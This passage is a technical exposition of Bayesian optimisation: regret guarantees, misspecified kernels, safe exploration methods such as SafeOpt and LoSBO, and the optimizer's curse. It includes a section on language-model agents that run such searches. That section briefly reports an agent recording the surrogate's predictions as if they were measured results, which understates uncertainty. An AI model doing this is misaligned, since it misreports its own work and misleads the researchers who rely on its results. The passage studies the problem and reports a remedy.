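Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first general guarantees on how fast a rule of this kind improves. They studied the upper-confidence rule and bounded its cumulative regret R_T over T trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T)

where C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ²) depends on the noise variance λ², and γ_T is the maximum information gain, explained below. For a finite list of N candidate settings, the proof uses β_t = 2 log(N t² π² / 6δ).

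The proof has three steps. First, this β is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, the true score lies within an interval of √β standard deviations either side of the prediction at every setting and in every round. Second, when these intervals hold, the chosen setting's upper bound is at least as high as the optimum's upper bound, which is at least as high as the optimum's true score. The shortfall in that round is therefore at most the width of the chosen setting's interval, 2√β s. A trial with a large shortfall must have had a wide interval, so its result reduces the surrogate's uncertainty. Third, a search can encounter only a limited amount of uncertainty over T rounds, and information gain measures that limit.

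The information gain of a set of trials is the mutual information between their noisy results and the unknown function, or how much the results reduce uncertainty about it:

I = ½ log |I + K/λ²|

In the determinant, I is the identity matrix and K is the kernel table, as before. For a signal variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, one trial gives 1.63 nats of information. Repeating it adds 0.34, while a trial two length scales away adds 1.62. γ_T is the largest information gain possible from T trials. It grows slowly if the kernel assumes a very smooth function, because a few well-spread trials then reveal most of the function. For the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1), so the average regret R_T/T goes to zero.

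For the Matérn kernel the guarantee is much weaker. With ν = 5/2 and the reactor's six settings, the regret bound that Srinivas and colleagues derived grows roughly as T^0.95, so halving the guaranteed average regret would take more than 400,000 times as many trials. Later work tightened the analysis, and *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) gives the optimal rate as about T^0.77 for this kernel and six inputs. At that rate, halving the guaranteed average regret would take about 21 times as many trials.

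These results describe long searches. Suppose the chemist has 1,000 candidate settings, a signal variance of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.2, 20 runs and δ = 0.1. The first bound is then at least 69 in total, or about 3.5 signal standard deviations per run. Picking settings at random would usually do as well as this bound guarantees. The theoretical multiplier is also very cautious, rising from 4.4 on the first run to 5.6 on the twentieth. In tests on random functions with 1,000 candidates, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing β by 5, which would lower the chemist's multiplier to between 2.0 and 2.5. On temperature readings from 46 sensors, the tuned rule and expected improvement performed about equally well and clearly beat the other rules. On traffic data from 357 sensors, probability of improvement did as well as those two.

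The first form of the guarantee assumes that the true function is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the surrogate uses, so the kernel and its length scale are exactly right, and that the noise is normal with a known variance. The second form allows any fixed function with a bounded norm in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and noise with any distribution that has known bounds. The norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel, and the rule requires a known upper limit for it. Neither form includes the other, because a random draw from a Gaussian process is almost surely too rough to have a finite norm.

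The second form also gives a weaker bound, with a term that grows as γ_T√T. With six inputs and the Matérn kernel, this term grows faster than T, so the bound guarantees nothing. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) notes that a different algorithm achieves a bound of order √(T γ_T) under the same assumption, and that Thompson sampling has regret bounds of the same order as the upper-confidence rule. Both forms take the kernel as given, so neither covers the usual practice of refitting the length scale after every trial.

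### When the kernel is wrong

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) covers the case where the true function lies outside the assumed class. The true function may differ from some function of bounded norm by up to ε at every setting. "Misspecified" here refers to the surrogate, so ε contributes to estimation error, not specification error.

Such an error acts like a fixed bias of up to ε in the measurements, as seen by the surrogate. Repeating a run doesn't average it away, and the usual confidence intervals can shrink until they exclude the truth. If the chemist knows ε, the remedy is to widen the intervals by adding ε√t/λ to the multiplier in round t. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.2, this adds 0.5 by the 25th trial and 1.0 by the hundredth, so the rule explores more as the search goes on. The regret is then at most of the order of

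B√(γ_T T) + γ_T√T + εT√γ_T

where B is the limit on the norm. The last term grows at least in proportion to the number of trials, so the guaranteed average regret no longer goes to zero. Part of this is unavoidable, since Bogunovic and Krause also prove that in general no algorithm can avoid a regret of order εT. If ε is 2 percentage points of yield, an average loss of about that size may persist however long the chemist searches.

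But ε is usually unknown. For that case they propose a phased algorithm that tests the settings where the surrogate is least certain and eliminates those that look too poor to be the best. It achieves nearly the same bound without needing ε as an input, and it loses little if the kernel is right. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* improves the bound to about √(γ_T T) + εT for kernels that meet certain conditions. Its algorithm does need ε, and it divides the search space into ever smaller regions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the extra regret from a wrong kernel is then as small as the lower bound permits.

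These results concern small errors, whether or not their size is known. For most common kernels and any continuous objective, some function of finite norm comes within any chosen ε of the objective, but its norm may be enormous. If a chemist sets the length scale far too long, the mistake can be treated as a large ε or a large norm bound B, and the guarantee is poor either way.

### Starting, maximising and handling noise

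An acquisition rule isn't useful until the surrogate has enough data to fit its length scale and noise, so the first few runs are chosen without one. Frazier describes using a space-filling design, often uniformly random settings. Ax, a widely used optimisation package, starts with five points from a Sobol sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random draws. Each starting run leaves one fewer for the search, but the two-trial example shows the danger of starting with too few.

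The software then has to find the setting with the highest rating at each step. The rating usually has many local peaks, so the software climbs from many starting points and keeps the best result. Expected improvement is easy to climb because its slope has a formula, except far from any promising setting, where the rating can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero and has no slope to follow. Current packages, including Ax, therefore maximise the logarithm of expected improvement. The knowledge gradient is harder to maximise because its rating comes from simulation. Frazier suggests 10 starting points, 100 steps from each and 1,000 simulated results to rate each end point. The regret bounds assume that the software finds the true maximum every time.

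Noise complicates expected improvement because the chemist no longer knows the best score so far. The highest measurement is a poor substitute, since it may have come from a lucky run. A common fix sets f* to the highest posterior mean among the tested settings, which would be 0.96 instead of 1.0 in the example with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. Frazier argues for a more principled version that computes how much a new trial would raise this highest mean, allowing for changes to the estimates at old settings. The knowledge gradient and entropy search don't need this change, and Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient can perform much better than expected improvement when noise is substantial.

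### Batches and stopping

A laboratory with several reactors can run several settings at once. Taking the settings with the highest individual ratings is a poor way to fill a batch, because they are often near neighbours that would return almost the same result. Expected improvement extends to a batch of q settings by counting only the best result:

EI(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(max f(xᵢ) − f*, 0)]

In the two-trial example, running x = 1 and x = 3 together is worth 0.29. This is almost the sum of their separate ratings, because the two scores are negatively correlated and rarely both beat 1.0. Two noiseless runs at x = 1 would be worth only 0.150, the same as one run.

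Maximising this formula over q settings at once takes a lot of computation. An approximation called the constant liar chooses the settings one by one, each time treating the previous choice as if it had already returned a fixed value, usually its predicted score. This made-up result removes the uncertainty around that setting, so the next choice moves elsewhere. Other methods optimise the whole batch directly, and Frazier reports their use for up to 128 parallel evaluations. Thompson sampling needs no change, since each reactor can have its own random curve.

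The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. A chemist who can put a price on a run can instead stop when the highest expected improvement falls below that price. In the example, the highest expected improvement is about 0.167, at x = 1.25, so a run that costs the equivalent of 0.2 would not be worth its price. This rule considers only the next run, so it can stop too early when two or three more runs together would have been worth their price.

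Alternatively, the chemist can stop once the most they could still gain is small enough. The regret proof shows how to bound this gain. If the intervals hold everywhere, the optimum cannot exceed the highest upper bound, so the remaining gain is at most that bound minus the best score so far. With a multiplier of 2, the highest upper bound in the example is 2.21, near x = 3.3, so the chemist could gain at most 1.21.

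Both rules rely on the surrogate's error bars. If the length scale is too long, expected improvement can fall to almost zero and the gap can close while a better setting remains untested. Low ratings everywhere are therefore a reason to check the calibration before ending the search.

### Language-model agents that run the search

In standard Bayesian optimisation, someone fixes the kernel, the acquisition rule and the search ranges before the first run. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* gives these decisions to a language-model agent called Sara. Between runs, Sara can get predictions and proposed settings from the surrogate, narrow the ranges or switch the acquisition rule. It can then accept a proposal, choose a different setting or stop. Halfway through one search, the instruction changed from minimising a loss within a computing budget to mapping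 the trade-off between loss and computing use. Sara reformulated the problem and kept all the earlier results.

On one of the simulated reactions, a Buchwald–Hartwig amination, Sara's median gap to the best possible yield after 40 runs was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for Ax and 38.8 for the method that gets each setting directly from a language model. Without a description of the reaction, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax.

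To find out what the surrogate contributed, the researchers gave the same agent the same instructions but hid the surrogate's predictions and proposals. On the chemistry problems, this version reached similar final yields, probably because most of the settings in these simulations affect the yield almost independently, so the agent could tune them one at a time. The lack of a surrogate alone therefore can't explain why the direct method failed on these problems. The surrogate did make a clear difference on standard test functions whose inputs interact.

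One problem with those test functions is that language models have seen them in training. The researchers had renamed the inputs, rescaled them and moved each optimum by up to a quarter of every input's range. In the records of the runs without the surrogate, the agent still explicitly identified the function in 4 of 10 runs on the six-input Hartmann function, 3 of 10 on a constrained version and all 10 on the ten-input Ackley function. Its progress sped up at about the point where it recognised the function. The researchers saw no such recognition in the records of the full system, but this is only weak evidence that memory played no part, because an agent need not write down everything that influences its choices.

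They therefore also tested both versions on random draws from a Gaussian process, which cannot have been in any training data. With 4 to 16 inputs, the version with the surrogate did substantially better throughout. This rules out memorisation of the functions, but the test also favours the surrogate, which is a Gaussian process with a similar kernel. The surrogate may help less on real objectives.

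*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems where nobody can list the candidates in advance, such as designing molecules, antibody sequences and training programs for neural networks. A surrogate can rank only candidates that have been proposed, so in this system a language model generates and edits them, and an acquisition rule selects which to refine and which to evaluate. On antibody design, the system reached a mean binding energy 18.2% lower (lower is better) than a language model alone after 200 evaluation steps. On molecular design with several objectives, it improved on both the language model alone and classical Bayesian optimisation by more than 60%, measured by the volume of outcomes that its best trade-offs dominate. With a weak language model, it was merely competitive with a specialised Bayesian optimiser for antibodies.

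Agents also make mistakes that a fixed program does not. Without an explicit instruction to take charge, Sara could accept every proposal from the surrogate, which makes the system a more expensive version of ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In a few early experiments, the agent recorded the surrogate's predictions as measured results. Fitting the surrogate to its own predictions lowers its estimated uncertainty without any new measurement. Explicitly prohibiting this in the agent's instructions was effective.

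## Keeping the trials safe while searching

In the two-trial example, a chemist using an upper-confidence rule with a multiplier of 2 would test about x = 3.3, where the upper bound is highest. The rule does not account for how harmful a bad result would be. If a very low score means an overheated reactor, the chemist has to find out which settings cause overheating while avoiding them.

Researchers usually call the problem constrained Bayesian optimisation when only the final choice has to meet a constraint and a trial that breaches it only wastes a day. They usually call it safe Bayesian optimisation when every trial has to meet the constraint, because a breach could injure a patient or destroy a robot. The two problems need different methods.

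### When only the final choice must meet the constraint

Suppose the product may contain at most 5% of some impurity, and each run measures both the score and the impurity c(x). The chemist fits a separate surrogate to the impurity and counts a gain in score only if the setting also meets the limit. If the two surrogates treat score and impurity as independent, the average gain is a product, called constrained expected improvement:

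CEI(x) = EI(x) × P(c(x) ≤ 5%)

The best score so far, f*, now means the best score among settings that met the limit. In the example, expected improvement is 0.150 at x = 1 and 0.149 at x = 3. If the impurity surrogate gives x = 1 a 60% chance of meeting the limit and x = 3 a 90% chance, multiplying expected improvement by these chances gives ratings of 0.090 and 0.134, so the chemist tries x = 3.

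This rule offers little protection during the search, since a large enough possible gain can outweigh a high chance of breaking the constraint. It offers none if the constraint is a minimum for the score itself. Any trial that beats the best score is already above the minimum, so the constraint doesn't affect the ratings. With a minimum of −0.5, x = 3 keeps its rating of 0.149, although it has an 8.6% chance of scoring below −0.5 according to the surrogate.

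### SafeOpt step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the standard method for keeping every trial safe. It is designed for problems in which every score must stay at or above a threshold h. SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings and needs a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the score can change. If L is 2, for example, scores at settings one unit apart differ by at most 2.

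1. Start from a seed set, which contains at least one setting already known to be safe.
2. Compute UCB(x) and the matching lower confidence bound, LCB(x) = μ(x) − √β s(x), for every setting, and keep the tightest bounds found so far.
3. Add a setting x′ to the certified safe set if some certified setting x satisfies LCB(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Even if the score at x is as low as its bound allows and falls as fast as L allows, it is still above the threshold at x′.
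4. Find the expanders. These are certified settings where a good result could certify new ones, meaning that UCB(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some uncertified x′.
5. Find the maximisers, the certified settings that could still be the best. Their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
6. Run the most uncertain setting among the expanders and maximisers, then update the surrogate and repeat from step 2.

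At the end, the chemist reports the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

The method includes expanders because a search for high scores alone can get stuck. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that picks the setting with the highest upper bound within the safe set. It sometimes skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, and so failed to certify the better region beyond them as safe.

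They also describe a version that does without L and certifies a setting whenever its own lower bound is above the threshold. With a threshold of −0.5 and bounds of two standard deviations, the lower bounds in the two-trial example are

x = 1: 0.801 − 2 × 0.593 = −0.385

x = 3: 0.580 − 2 × 0.792 = −1.004

This version certifies x = 1 but not x = 3. If the candidates are spaced 0.1 apart, the safe set runs from −0.4 to 2.7. Its most uncertain member is x = 2.7, with a prediction of 0.75 ± 0.62. This setting is also a maximiser, because its upper bound of 1.99 is above the 1.0 already measured at x = 2. The chemist therefore runs x = 2.7 next. A result above about 0.18 would certify x = 3, and has an 82% chance under the surrogate. The search moves outwards in short steps from settings it has already certified.

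### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the search eventually finds a setting within a chosen margin ε of the best safely reachable score. The best safely reachable score may be well below the best score overall. If the curve drops below −0.5 at x = 4 and rises to a high peak at x = 6, a search that starts at x = 2 will never reach the peak.

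The proof requires a safe seed set, a correct L, and noise that averages to zero and never exceeds a known size. The chemist must also know a limit on the score's norm, the measure of roughness used in the regret guarantees. Here a wrong limit can cause an accident as well as a slow search.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with the ordinary upper-confidence rule on random functions, film ratings, and muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats. The ordinary rule soon made unsafe choices, while SafeOpt made them very rarely. For the spinal problem, however, they had fitted the kernel to data from 351 earlier stimulations, which a clinician starting with one safe setting would not have.

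### The bounds used in practice

The theorem also requires a very large multiplier. Its formula is

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where B limits the squared norm and γ_t is the maximum information gain. With a signal variance of 1, a noise level of 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier √β is already at least 77 in the first round. Bounds of 77 standard deviations would certify almost nothing.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, warned that practitioners often replace such bounds with rules of thumb, which breaks the guarantee. They derived a much smaller multiplier that a computer can calculate from the trials. In the notation used here, for noise variance λ² below 1, it is

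√β = B + (R/λ) √(2I + 2 log(1/δ))

Here B is an upper bound on the norm itself, R describes the size of the noise, and I is the information gain from the trials actually made. In the case above, if R = λ, the first-round multiplier falls from at least 77 to B + 2.8.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of still used a rule of thumb, typically a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. To test whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions of one input, all with a norm of 10, and ran each method 10,000 times on each function, with the correct kernel and 20 trials per run. The table below compares a fixed multiplier of 2 with calculated multipliers that assume different norms, and with LoSBO, their alternative method. Performance is how far the search got from the safety threshold towards the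 function's maximum, as a share of the full distance.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
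| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The fixed multiplier caused an unsafe trial in about 4% of runs on average, but in more than a quarter of runs on the worst function. A user can't tell beforehand which kind of function they have, so the average isn't very reassuring. Using the correct norm eliminated the unsafe trials, but nearly a third of the searches never got started.

The two-trial example shows why the norm matters so much. For noiseless results, the multiplier that covers every function of norm up to B is exactly

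√(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y)

When the prior mean is zero, the subtracted term is the squared norm of the surrogate's mean curve, which is 1.135 here. The formula holds because the squared norm of the true function is the sum of the squared norms of the mean curve and the remaining error, and an error with norm c is at most c × s(x) at any setting. Two standard deviations are therefore enough only if the true function's norm is at most 2.27. If that norm is 10, the multiplier must be 9.9, and the chemist could certify only settings within about 0.15 of a tested one.

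Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer use ordinary knowledge of a system to set an upper limit on the norm. Choosing a very large limit to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because the search then stalls and it is unclear how large a limit would be enough.

Too long a length scale can also make the search unsafe. With a length scale of 4 instead of 1, the surrogate's prediction at x = 3 is 1.14 ± 0.12, so the two-standard-deviation rule immediately certifies x = 3 as safe. Fiedler and colleagues also found unsafe trials when they gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length scale four times too long.

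### Safety from a limit on the slope

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) takes the surrogate out of the safety decision. If a run at x returned y, and noise never exceeds E, the true score at x is at least y − E. LoSBO certifies x′ if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

Suppose the chemist knows that L = 2 and E = 0.1. The result of 1.0 at x = 2 certifies every x from 1.3 to 2.7, and the result of 0.5 at x = 0 certifies every x from −0.45 to 0.45. Neither result certifies x = 1, although the two-standard-deviation rule did.

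If L and E are correct, all trials are safe with certainty, instead of with probability 1 − δ. LoSBO still uses the surrogate to choose among the certified settings, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't make them unsafe, and the chemist can adjust the multiplier freely. However, SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore properly on some unusual functions, though they did not see this in their experiments.

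SafeOpt and LoSBO need a finite grid, which makes them impractical beyond about three inputs. With 100 values for each of the reactor's six settings, the grid would have a trillion points. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose another version, which applies the ordinary upper-confidence rule inside the region that LoSBO's condition certifies. This region consists of a ball around each tested setting, and standard software can search each ball without a grid. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) instead choose safe trials by the information they are expected to provide.

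The chemist still has to know L. In the experiments above, the researchers calculated it from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO received a correct value. A real user would have to find L another way. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from trials is circular, because L is needed to keep those trials safe. Even so, an engineer is much more likely to know how fast a temperature can rise than a function's norm.

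### Varied noise and constraints that nobody observes

A firm limit on the noise may also be hard to find. Radar readings and network delays occasionally produce extreme values, and on many machines the noise depends on the setting. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, replace the firm limit with a simulated one. Before each trial, the computer draws many random values from a model of the noise and takes the largest as the limit. Their formula gives the number of draws needed. For one objective and one constraint, with a 1% chance that noise exceeds the limit and 99% confidence in that figure over the whole search, I calculate about 700 draws for the first trial and 1,400 for the twentieth.

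The draws take almost no computation, and the method works for any noise the user can simulate. But the user needs a realistic noise model, and the proof still assumes the norm is known, so the main objection to SafeOpt applies too. The multiplier also contains the combined size of all the noise limits so far, so the bounds can become very conservative in a long search.

Sometimes a safety constraint depends on an outcome that nobody can observe. A drug trial might require that no patient does much worse than they would have on the standard treatment, but that outcome is unknown for a patient who takes the new drug. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate it from earlier patients who had the standard treatment. They train a predictor on some of these patients and measure its errors on the others. With 99 patients in the second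 group, adding the 95th smallest error to a new prediction gives an upper limit on the missing outcome that holds with 95% probability, provided the new patient is comparable to the earlier ones. The search then counts a trial as safe only if the new drug's result is no more than an agreed margin below this limit.

This method caps the share of unsafe trials at a rate the user chooses, such as 1%, and widens the surrogate's bounds when unsafe trials become too frequent. Avery and colleagues report that it kept to the chosen rate in tests on a chemical reaction simulator and on film ratings. A cap of 1% still permits five unsafe trials among 500 patients, and the method counts a slight breach of the safety limit the same as a fatal one. If the new patients are older than the earlier ones, the method can give more weight to older patients in the earlier data, but it can't correct for a difference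 that nobody recorded.

### Robots and mobile networks

According to Stenger and colleagues, safe Bayesian optimisation entered control engineering and robotics in 2016, when researchers used it to tune a controller. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to several constraints, each with its own surrogate, so that, for example, a drone could be tuned for speed while staying within separate limits on tilt and position. *GoSafe* (2021) extended SafeOpt for robot learning with a backup controller that can take over if a trial looks likely to become unsafe.

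Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have reportedly succeeded on robots despite using fixed multipliers. These successes are evidence that the rule of thumb often works, but they can't establish that the accident rate is low. If 4% of searches contained an unsafe trial, a laboratory that ran 20 independent searches would have a 44% chance of seeing none. Hardware evidence for more recent methods is also limited. Tokmak and colleagues, for example, tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm only in simulation.

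A few accidents may be acceptable if a fall only ends the run. Fiedler and colleagues note that a method that learns from crashes can then explore more aggressively than SafeOpt and find a better controller.

Mobile networks have a similar problem, because changing an antenna's tilt can cut off users and a trial may take a day. A small or badly placed seed set can trap SafeOpt near a poor setting, so Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, start the search with data from another antenna. They choose that antenna by comparing how the two respond to changes in beam width, then copy ten points from its tilt model. In simulation, this made the early search more efficient than it was with the version of SafeOpt for several constraints. But the copied points narrow the new antenna's error bars, so if the two antennas respond differently to tilt, the search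 could certify a setting that cuts users off.

### When the safety measure is wrong

All these methods judge safety by a measured quantity, which can be misspecified just as the objective can. In the spinal experiment, Sui and colleagues wanted to avoid stimulation that was painful or set back recovery, but their safety threshold was a minimum level of muscle activity. Stimulation that caused severe pain would have counted as safe if it also produced strong muscle activity.

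Even a small bias in the safety measurement matters with SafeOpt, because it deliberately tests settings near the edge of the safe set. Suppose the reactor's sensor overstates the safety score by 0.1 everywhere. A setting that measures −0.45 appears to be above the threshold of −0.5, but its real score is −0.55. The chemist could run this unsafe setting even with exact knowledge of L, the norm and the noise.

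## Why the best-looking option disappoints

When the budget runs out, the chemist has to report a setting and the yield to expect from it. Suppose the search went well, so the last ten runs all used settings with a true yield of 84%, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each measurement is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 87%, so a factory that plans for that yield will fall about 3 points short.

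Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. Ranking options by their estimates favours those with positive errors, so on average the chosen option is worth less than its estimate. The older term "winner's curse" comes from auctions of an object that is worth the same to every bidder, where the bidder who most overestimates the value tends to win. Thaler (1988) explains that a rational bidder has to estimate the object's value given that their own bid wins. Recent papers often use the two terms interchangeably.

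### How large the disappointment is

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be an option's true value and V its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate w and the option with the highest true value b. Then

V_w − v_w ≥ V_w − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

The first inequality holds because v_b is at least as high as v_w, and the second because V_w is the highest estimate. The estimate for b is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. The proof does not require normal errors, equal noise or independence.

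The size of the disappointment does depend on these things. If n options have equal true values and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the disappointment is simply the largest error, which averages

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

because one error equals x while the other n − 1 are below it. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general form of this integral, which a computer can evaluate. The result is 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The growth is slow, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of √(2 log n), which is 5.3 for a million options.

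Equal true values are the worst case, because no amount of skill could tell the options apart by value. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the errors' standard deviation at 1:

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

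These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original article printed 0.22 for a separation of 1, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old table. Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to a simulation error. The old figures match the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, which is smaller than the gap for the chosen option because the chosen option is sometimes not the best one.

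Overestimation is worst when the options are equally good, and a successful search moves towards this case because its later trials cluster at settings that are almost equally good. Correlated errors reduce the overestimation. Consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overestimated 75% of the time, because only one estimate has to be too high. If the errors always agree, the chosen option is overestimated only half the time, so there is no bias on average. Neighbouring settings in a surrogate share most of their error, so a million candidates on a fine grid behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

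### Shrinking the winner's estimate

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over repeated studies of the same option. But a decision-maker has one study in which an option came out high, and needs to know how good options with such high estimates are on average. Smith and Winkler propose calculating that average with Bayes' theorem before ranking the options.

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the errors have standard deviation λ. The posterior density of v given the estimate V is proportional to

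exp(−(v − m)²/2σ² − (V − v)²/2λ²)

This is a normal density, so its mean is at its peak, where (v − m)/σ² = (V − v)/λ². Solving for v gives

posterior mean = m + α(V − m), where α = σ²/(σ² + λ²)

The formula moves each estimate towards the prior mean, so statisticians call the method shrinkage. In the earlier yield example, α was 0.9, so the estimate moved a tenth of the way from the measured 75% to the prior mean of 60%.

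Shrinkage matters more when errors are as large as the real differences. Take 100 options whose true values have mean 0, with σ and λ both equal to 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Half of the variance in the estimates is error, so on average half of the winner's estimate is error too, and its true value averages 1.77. Halving the estimate removes the bias. This works only if the analyst knows how noisy the estimates are:

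| Assumed error | Share of the estimate kept (α) | Predicted value of the winner | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −1.06 |

An analyst who assumes an error of 0.5 removes only 40% of the bias. Assuming an error of 2 makes the prediction too low by 1.06, which could lead a firm to reject an option that was worth its cost.

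Shrinkage doesn't change which option wins in any of these cases, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor. The best of the 100 options has an average true value of 2.51, so the option with the highest estimate falls short of the best by 0.73 on average, with or without the correction. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) describes the curse as over-optimism about the value of a decision rather than a bad decision.

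When some estimates are noisier than others, though, the correction can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box has its exact count, 50, on its lid. Each of the other nine is labelled with its true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so picking the highest label yields five fewer coins than picking the exact one.

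Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the probability distributions. In this example, the noise is known and the rest can be estimated from the nine numbers. They have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. This leaves about 5 for real differences, so α is 0.07 and the 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact 50. Estimating the prior from the options is called empirical Bayes. Nine options are too few to do it reliably, and a slightly different set of rolls could have reversed the choice.

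### What to report after a search

The posterior mean of a Gaussian process applies the same shrinkage to many related settings at once. After one trial, its formula at the tested setting reduces to the one above, with σ² as the signal variance and λ² as the noise variance. In the opening example, if the ten settings are close together, the surrogate treats the results almost as ten measurements of the same yield, so its posterior mean is close to their average, which has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The chemist should therefore report the posterior mean and its error bar instead of the highest measurement.

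If the prior is correct, choosing the setting with the highest posterior mean introduces no bias at all. Let D be the data from all the runs and x* the setting that the chemist picks. The choice depends only on D, so once D is known, x* is fixed, and the average true score there is by definition μ(x*):

E[f(x*) − μ(x*) | D] = 0

This holds for every D, whether the chemist compared three candidates or a million. Using earlier results to choose later trials doesn't change this, because the surrogate already takes those results into account.

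The surrogate does have to include the bad results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove the same kind of result for companies that test many different product changes and launch the successful ones. They note that a company does need to correct for selection if it tests a single change several times and keeps only the tests that passed. Similarly, a chemist who ran one setting five times and entered only the best result would get a posterior mean that is too high.

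The lack of bias also holds only on average over objectives drawn from the prior, so a wrong prior can bring the curse back. If the fitted noise level is far too small, α is close to 1, and the posterior mean at a tested setting is almost the raw measurement. An overly long length scale distorts predictions at untested settings. In the two-trial example, a length scale of 4 gives a prediction of 1.18 at x = 4, close to the highest anywhere on the curve. If the correct length scale is 1, the average score there is only 0.13. A chemist who reports the highest prediction would choose an untested setting in this region, and comparing more candidates gives the search more chances to find such mistakes. Reporting only tested settings gives some protection.

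### When to run the winner again

Fresh runs at the chosen setting avoid the problem, because their errors had no influence on the choice. The average of r repeats has a standard error of λ/√r, so with a noise level of 2 points, four repeats give a standard error of 1 point. The chemist can report this average separately or add the new runs to the surrogate for a more precise estimate.

Repemeasurements are most useful when the chosen setting is untested, when the surrogate has failed its calibration checks, or when someone will rely on the number, for example to promise a delivery. They can also change the decision if the leading settings have similar results and the noise is large. They add little if measurements are almost noiseless and the chemist has already tested the winner. Choosing again among the repeated settings brings back some of the bias. If the chemist runs three equally good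 finalists four times each and reports the best average, that average is too high by about 0.85 points.

Repeating a measurement helps only if the error is new each time. Machine-learning researchers often score options on a fixed set of test questions, and scoring the winner again on the same questions mostly reproduces the same error. Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection.

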